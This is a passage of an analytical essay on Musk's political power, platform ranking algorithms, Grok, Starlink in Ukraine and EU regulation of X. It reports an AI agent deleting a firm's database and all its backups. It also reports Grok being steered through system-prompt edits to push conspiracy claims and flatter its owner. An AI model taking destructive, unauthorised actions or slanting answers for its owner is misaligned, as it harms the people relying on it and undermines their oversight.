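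Musk had good business reasons to want influence in Washington. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff argue in *Muskismus* that he built his empire in alliance with the state, and SpaceX does depend largely on contracts from NASA and the military. Cuenca and Caro (2024), in *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, also find that his ideology matches his commercial interests. This doesn't settle which came first, since people often adopt beliefs that suit their financial interests.

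Musk's resentment was also visible by December 2021, when he posted that he wanted to trace the "woke mind virus", his name for left-wing identity politics. Maschewski and Nosthoff (2025), in *Löschen als Regierungsprogramm*, follow the phrase from that post to the second Trump administration, where they think it became a kind of government programme. In 2024 Musk told the psychologist Jordan Peterson that he had vowed to destroy this "virus" after his daughter's gender transition. Another grievance dated from earlier in 2021, and Musk complained about it for years: Biden had held a White House event on electric cars without inviting Tesla, which made more of them at the time than any other American company.

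Musk got his programme in January 2025, when Trump renamed an existing technology office the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). According to Sozialismus (2025), Trump widened the office's mandate to include finding savings, which Musk had estimated at $2 trillion. That was more than the discretionary budget, the roughly $1.8 trillion that Congress approves each year for everything from the army to the national parks. DOGE's savings fell far short of Musk's estimate, and total federal spending rose in 2025.

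DOGE did, however, help to dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency that Congress had established by law. A federal judge found in March 2025 that this probably violated the constitution, but an appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. The dismantling is better evidence for the charge of contempt for democracy than any essay. Whatever Musk believes about democracy, there is reason to object when an unelected campaign donor helps to close an agency that only Congress may abolish. The closure also made little sense as a way of saving money, because foreign aid was about one per cent of the budget.

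Germany is a clearer test because Musk had less to gain there. On 28 December 2024, Axel Springer's newspaper Welt am Sonntag published a guest column online in which he called the AfD the country's last spark of hope. Fortune reports that critics said he lacked even a superficial understanding of the party's policies. The head of the paper's opinion section resigned. *Naively Falling for Elon Musk* (2025), a commentary from the Austrian daily Der Standard on Watching America, called Musk a global security risk.

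Musk justified the column by pointing to his investments in Germany, but the AfD was a poor choice for someone selling electric cars. The party defends the combustion engine, and its politicians in Brandenburg had opposed Tesla's factory near Berlin. In 2025 Tesla's German sales fell by almost half, though ageing models and new competitors also contributed. Conviction or resentment explains this episode better than commercial interest, which would have led Musk to keep quiet.

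Stöcker complained to ZEVEDI about Musk and Björn Höcke in June 2024, half a year before the column. In a short exchange on X that spring, Musk had asked Höcke, who was facing trial for using a Nazi slogan, why the slogan was illegal. Stöcker's alarm looked well founded after the endorsement and Musk's live conversation with AfD leader Alice Weidel in January 2025, though the question to Höcke could have been curiosity.

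It is unclear whether Musk's intervention won the AfD votes. Thorsten Benner, the director of a Berlin policy institute, said in an interview published by GPPi (2025) that few Germans would vote for the party because an American billionaire told them to. He worried more that a major publisher had given space to an open endorsement, which he called a milestone in making the party seem normal. The AfD stood at about 19% in the polls before Musk's intervention and won 20.8% in February. A rise that small could have many causes, including a knife attack in Aschaffenburg and a fierce debate on migration. Benner's fear about normalisation is plausible, but votes alone cannot confirm it.

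### The quarrel of June 2025

At Trump's inauguration, the heads of several large technology companies sat near the front. The Danish magazine Ræson (2026) concludes that Big Tech has become "Big Maga" and sees the outline of a "Trump-tech-industrial complex", a term that echoes President Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry. Marion Löffler sees a new form of political masculinity in the pairing of Trump and Musk, and reads this masculinity as a sign that capitalism and democracy are separating.

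Trump and Musk were the first in the alliance to fall out. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the national debt. On 5 June he claimed that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell by 14% that day.

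Trump and Musk explained their quarrel differently. Trump said Musk was angry because the bill ended support for electric cars. Musk replied that Trump could keep those cuts as long as he removed the wasteful spending. Both explanations fit the facts, since the bill threatened Tesla's income and Musk had also campaigned against public debt.

On 27 June, three weeks after his quarrel with Trump, Musk gave $5 million to Trump's main political action committee. Eight days later he announced a new party of his own, which came to nothing. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that the government could not do without most of them. In November Musk was back at the White House for a dinner. The two men needed each other, and their alliance looks based more on business than on shared beliefs.

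Other disputes had already shown how little Trump and the tech right agreed on. Musk wanted visas for foreign engineers, which much of Trump's base opposed, and he called Trump's trade adviser a moron over tariffs. Vance, supposedly the tech right's ally in the White House, had praised Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom many technology investors detested. Hanania (2025), a right-wing writer who had hoped the tech right would make conservatism smarter, complained that it had made conservatism "much dumber" and named Musk as the prime example.

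The executives also disagreed among themselves. In August 2024 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, backed Kamala Harris and said that Thiel's support for Trump had made it harder to get things done, as Fortune reported. Ben Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump with his partner Andreessen, announced in October that he would also give money to Harris. Zuckerberg endorsed nobody. Trump threatened him with life in prison during the campaign, and after the election Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration and paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought. Someone in his position had reason to sit near the front at the inauguration, whatever he thought of democracy.

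## Private control of AI and information networks, 2024 to 2026

The executives who sat near the front at Trump's inauguration ran or owned X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, where much of the public gets its news. Stöcker explains why this is dangerous by discussing the software first and then the owners. He gave his fullest account in June 2024 on the podcast of ZEVEDI, a German centre for responsible digitalisation.

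### What the ranking software rewards

Newspaper editors choose stories by how much an event matters, who is involved and how near it is. In Stöcker's example, Germans care more about a train derailment in Bavaria than one in India, unless the film star Til Schweiger is on the Indian train. Newsrooms weigh these criteria very differently, but the story also has to be true.

Each company chooses what its ranking algorithm optimizes for. According to Stöcker, Facebook's optimizes for interaction, meaning shares, comments and emoji reactions, and YouTube's for the time people spend watching, including the videos they watch afterwards. TikTok shows each new video to about ten accounts, and if enough of them respond, to a hundred and then a thousand. Posts that make people angry get a lot of interaction, so they rank higher, even if nobody at the company wants that. Someone who invents a story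 has an advantage over a reporter because he can design it to enrage people.

Stöcker saw that Google's search box for a while suggested asking whether the Holocaust was a lie, and that the results were full of deniers' websites. The software ranked a link higher if people clicked on it and didn't come back to the results for a long time. Holocaust deniers found those sites fascinating, so the sites moved up. Stöcker kept emailing Google's European press spokesman to say that the sites were still there.

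Stöcker cites a 2018 study in *Science* by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues as evidence that falsehoods do better online. They found that false stories on Twitter spread faster and further than true ones. But this doesn't show that an algorithm was responsible, because the data went back to 2006 and Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm only in 2016. For most of that time, people were passing on falsehoods in a feed sorted by date. People evidently like shocking claims even without a ranking algorithm, and it is still unclear how much the algorithm adds to their spread.

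Stöcker also complains that outsiders have trouble finding out what users see in their feeds. He told ZEVEDI that one person's TikTok may consist entirely of AfD videos and another's of martial arts and table-tennis tricks, and nobody else can look. A German expert on TikTok who went through the ten most successful videos of 2023 had never seen six of them. Researchers could ask a thousand Facebook users for access to their feeds, but users who agreed would break Facebook's terms, and the company could then stop the project.

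Stöcker was fairly calm about AI-made fakes. When Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024, computer game clips circulated on X as supposed footage of a third world war breaking out, and some had millions of views. He thought such fakes were still more common than AI-made ones because they took less work, though he said he had no representative study to support this. He expected AI fakes to increase as they became cheaper, and to do most harm when nobody had time to check. A fake picture of an attack on the Pentagon had already made American share indices dip.

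### A test of X's algorithm

An experiment from the summer of 2023 gives a better idea of the feed algorithm's effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users and randomly assigned them to X's chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. They did not need the company's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds.

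About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers could therefore study what happens when people switch the algorithm off and, among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, what happens when they switch it on. The second group changed:

| Users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
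| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Republican issues among their priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users follow while it is on. The algorithm promotes conservative posts and demotes those of traditional media, and some users start following conservative activists, whom they still follow after returning to the chronological feed. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

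The effects are modest and imprecisely estimated. The gap on Zelensky, the largest in the table, could plausibly be from 2 to 13 percentage points. The algorithm did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such loyalties may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

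Stöcker had told ZEVEDI that Musk was deliberately rebuilding X into a disinformation machine that appealed to the far right. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured political attitudes rather than belief in false claims, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk owned it. An algorithm built to hold attention might produce the same result without any political intent. The experiment is better evidence for Stöcker's account of the software than for his account of Musk's intentions. It does show that whoever controls the software can influence opinion without users noticing.

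### Who can change a chatbot's answers

A company that runs a chatbot supplies the answers itself, whereas a company that runs a feed decides which of other people's posts a user sees. Some of what shapes a chatbot's answers is slow and expensive to change, such as the texts the model learned from and the further training in which the company rewards the answers it prefers. It is much easier to change the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anyone with access can rewrite these instructions in minutes, for all users at once.

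xAI's chatbot Grok shows how this works. In February 2025 it was disregarding sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The Verge's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* (2025) recalls that the company blamed a change by an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began to bring up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in replies about almost anything. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, but not who.

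In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Less than a week later, the US defence department signed a $200 million contract with xAI, as Pautsch notes in *"Mechahitler" and the danger of unregulated chatbots*. Pautsch concludes that control of AI models should not rest with a few billionaires.

That autumn Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* inferred that someone had reprogrammed it to flatter him. Musk said users had manipulated it with leading questions, which is possible, since people enjoy getting chatbots to say absurd things.

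xAI's explanations may all be true. But then one employee could change, in the middle of the night, what a chatbot told the public about a political question. Outsiders noticed because the results were so crude, and they might have missed a subtler change. xAI did begin to publish Grok's system prompts after the episode in May. That lets people check the instructions, but not the training.

Stöcker's column *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity* (2026) is about a different problem, accidents caused by agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The head of a small software company reported that an agent had deleted his firm's database and all its backups in nine seconds, supposedly to solve a problem. Other developers told him he had given it too many permissions. Stöcker concedes that both views are possible, but he treats such accidents as early cases of the alignment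 problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want.

He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire. He doesn't mention Musk or Grok in the column, or discuss who owns the agents. But Wiener's warning leaves open whose purpose it should be, and a chatbot that repeats its owner's opinions may be perfectly aligned with the owner.

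Stöcker comes closer to discussing ownership when he writes about Meta. He warned in DER SPIEGEL that users should keep watching Zuckerberg's visions closely and with suspicion, because the collateral damage his company has caused over the years is legendary.

### Rivals and open models

Nobody has to use Grok, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have stronger models, and they compete hard with one another. Anyone can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. In July 2026 taz reported that open models were catching up with those of OpenAI and its rivals.

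Downloadable models are a good objection to the idea that a few billionaires will control what AI tells people, because a model's maker cannot change the answers of a copy someone has already downloaded. It is also easy to switch chatbots. Users who leave X lose their followers, but they lose very little by leaving Grok.

The objection is weaker where people don't choose their chatbot. Grok answers questions directly under posts on X, and Tesla has put it in its cars. Many people will use whatever is already there. Open models also solve only part of Europeans' dependence problem, since running one for millions of people takes a great deal of computing power.

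Counting companies can also overstate how independent their owners are. *Elon Musk, der gefährlichste Mensch der Welt* (Gigold, 2026) repeats reports that Musk has invested $1 billion in Skydance, David Ellison's media group, which owns CBS News and CNN. Ellison's father Larry, the founder of Oracle, put $1 billion into Musk's purchase of Twitter, and Oracle part-owns TikTok's American business.

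### Starshield in Ukraine

Switching is hardest with satellites. SpaceX operates more than 10,000 of them for its internet service Starlink and has a near-monopoly on rocket launches. The European Union ordered a network of about 290 satellites in 2024. The Trump administration has repeatedly pushed other countries to adopt or license Starlink during trade negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

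In October 2026 Ukrainian authorities could make only limited use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink, for about ten days. Gigold summarises the conflicting explanations. Musk first said that the US military, not SpaceX, controlled Starshield. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, contradicted him. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had ordered the restriction himself, and later that Trump had phoned to ask him to lift it. Service was back to normal on 24 October.

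Musk then gave another account, saying that Ukraine had violated Starlink's terms of use, that SpaceX had closed the "loophole", and that Starshield was a matter for the American government alone. He added that the Ukrainian front would collapse at once if someone switched Starlink off, and that this was not a threat.

If the Wall Street Journal is right, a businessman slowed an army's communications in wartime, and the president of the United States had to ask him to stop. Michele Scataglini, a space economist at Oxford whom Gigold quotes, says a single entrepreneur has more power than governments.

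Other scholars think this gets the relationship backwards. In the forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that states often conscript technology firms into their own strategies. They point to the rivalry with China, in which the US government treats chips, AI and data networks as national assets. Musk's last version of events would fit this view, as would the fact that he gave way after one phone call.

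Whether Musk or Washington restricted Starlink matters less to Ukraine than to the theory of tech billionaires' power, because the Ukrainians had no say either way and no equivalent network to turn to. Government control would at least give American voters and courts some influence over the decision, but Europeans would still depend on people they cannot vote out.

### The Digital Services Act against X

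Stöcker told ZEVEDI that a democracy cannot fight disinformation by banning lies, because some institution would have to decide what counts as a lie, and that institution would be totalitarian. But he says that a right to free speech does not include a right to reach. Twitter used nearly the same slogan under Musk, and in both cases someone must still decide which posts to show to fewer people. This is less of a problem for the claims Stöcker has in mind, which are clearly false and perhaps already illegal, such as slander. He adds that the courts cannot keep up, because the number of prosecutors did not increase when TikTok arrived.

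Stöcker expects more from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that regulates online platforms, the largest most strictly. It obliges those platforms to give researchers access to data and to name a contact for authorities. In June 2024 he thought that little of this worked yet. He compared the platforms to a monster truck rolling through the public sphere while far too small policemen wave their arms beside it.

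The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Shortly before Musk interviewed the AfD's Alice Weidel in January 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission was too slow, as Rankin (2025) reports in *Elon Musk EU urged to act over political interference by X owner*. The Commission watched the interview for misinformation, according to Mukherjee and Blenkinsop (2025) in *How Musk's interview with German AfD leader squares with EU laws*.

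It found no violation. PULSE-Z explains that the owner of a platform may endorse a party like any other citizen. The DSA addresses manipulation of the algorithm, so it does not cover the behaviour Stöcker criticised first, an owner campaigning in person. It could apply if X secretly pushed the owner's candidate into people's feeds, but the Commission needs to see how the algorithm works to prove that.

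On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. It found that X's sale of blue check marks misled users about who was behind an account, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking public data. Stöcker had complained about the check marks in 2022 and about researchers' access in 2024, so the decision supports him on both points. But it took two years and did not settle the harder questions of illegal content and disinformation.

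Musk responded that the EU should be abolished. Later that month the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the two heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Musk's alliance with Trump thus gave him a defence that an ordinary company does not have. In February 2026 X challenged the fine in court.

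Meanwhile, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people, an estimated three million in less than two weeks, according to Verfassungsblog. QOSHE's *Elon Musk's Alternate Grok Reality* (2026) reports that the EU threatened X with another fine if it did not act quickly. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into Grok. It also extended its inquiry into X's ranking algorithm because X planned to let Grok's technology choose the posts, which would mean that the company that writes the chatbot's instructions also used it to sort the news.

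The DSA also requires large platforms to offer a feed not based on user profiling. The experiment on X suggests that this option may not reverse the algorithm's effect on people who have already used it, since participants' opinions did not shift back when they switched it off.

### A platform that nobody can buy

In 2022 Stöcker told HAW Hamburg that the ideal would probably be a publicly funded communications network, independent of the state and free of the commercial need to keep people online. Germany already pays for its public broadcasters with a levy on households and could fund such a network in a similar way.

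Stöcker saw Mastodon as a possible basis for an alternative to the commercial platforms. It works much like Twitter, but anyone can run a server with the free software, and users of one server can talk to users of the others. The network has no single owner, so no billionaire could buy all of it. Stöcker conceded that some servers have only one or two operators, who would struggle with the technology, data protection and moderation if many users arrived. The servers also have no common rules, and he thought Mastodon would almost certainly face the same accusations of lax moderation as Twitter. He suggested that universities and other trustworthy institutions could run servers instead, but admitted that such alternatives keep appearing and have never caught on.

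One reason is that a platform without software designed to capture attention is less absorbing. In the experiment on X, people who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to keep using the platform. Another reason is that people go where others are. Objecting to elected politicians producing content for X, Stöcker told ZEVEDI that journalists are there because of the politicians and politicians because of the journalists, so if the politicians left, the journalists would too.

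Stöcker does not want everyone to leave every bad platform. He argued that the AfD reaches young people on TikTok who have no other source of information, and that other parties and journalists would be wrong to leave them to the AfD. The same could be said of X, though he accepts that people may reasonably decide differently there.

The German government decided to stay on X after the Weidel interview to reach as many people as possible. Verfassungsblog's *Reichweite reicht nicht* (2025) argues that this reason is unconvincing under constitutional law. Brussels Signal's *EU should have its own regulator-friendly X, TikTok and Instagram* (2025) reports that a leader of the German Greens called for European platforms at around the same time.

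Public money would not stop people from losing their followers when they leave X. Dröge (2026), who leads the Greens in the Bundestag, therefore proposes in *Should I stay or should I go* that the EU use the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, to make services interoperable. People on different networks could then exchange messages, much as they can with different email providers, and it would be easier to leave X for a European alternative. Dröge thinks the technology for this already exists and only the political will is missing.
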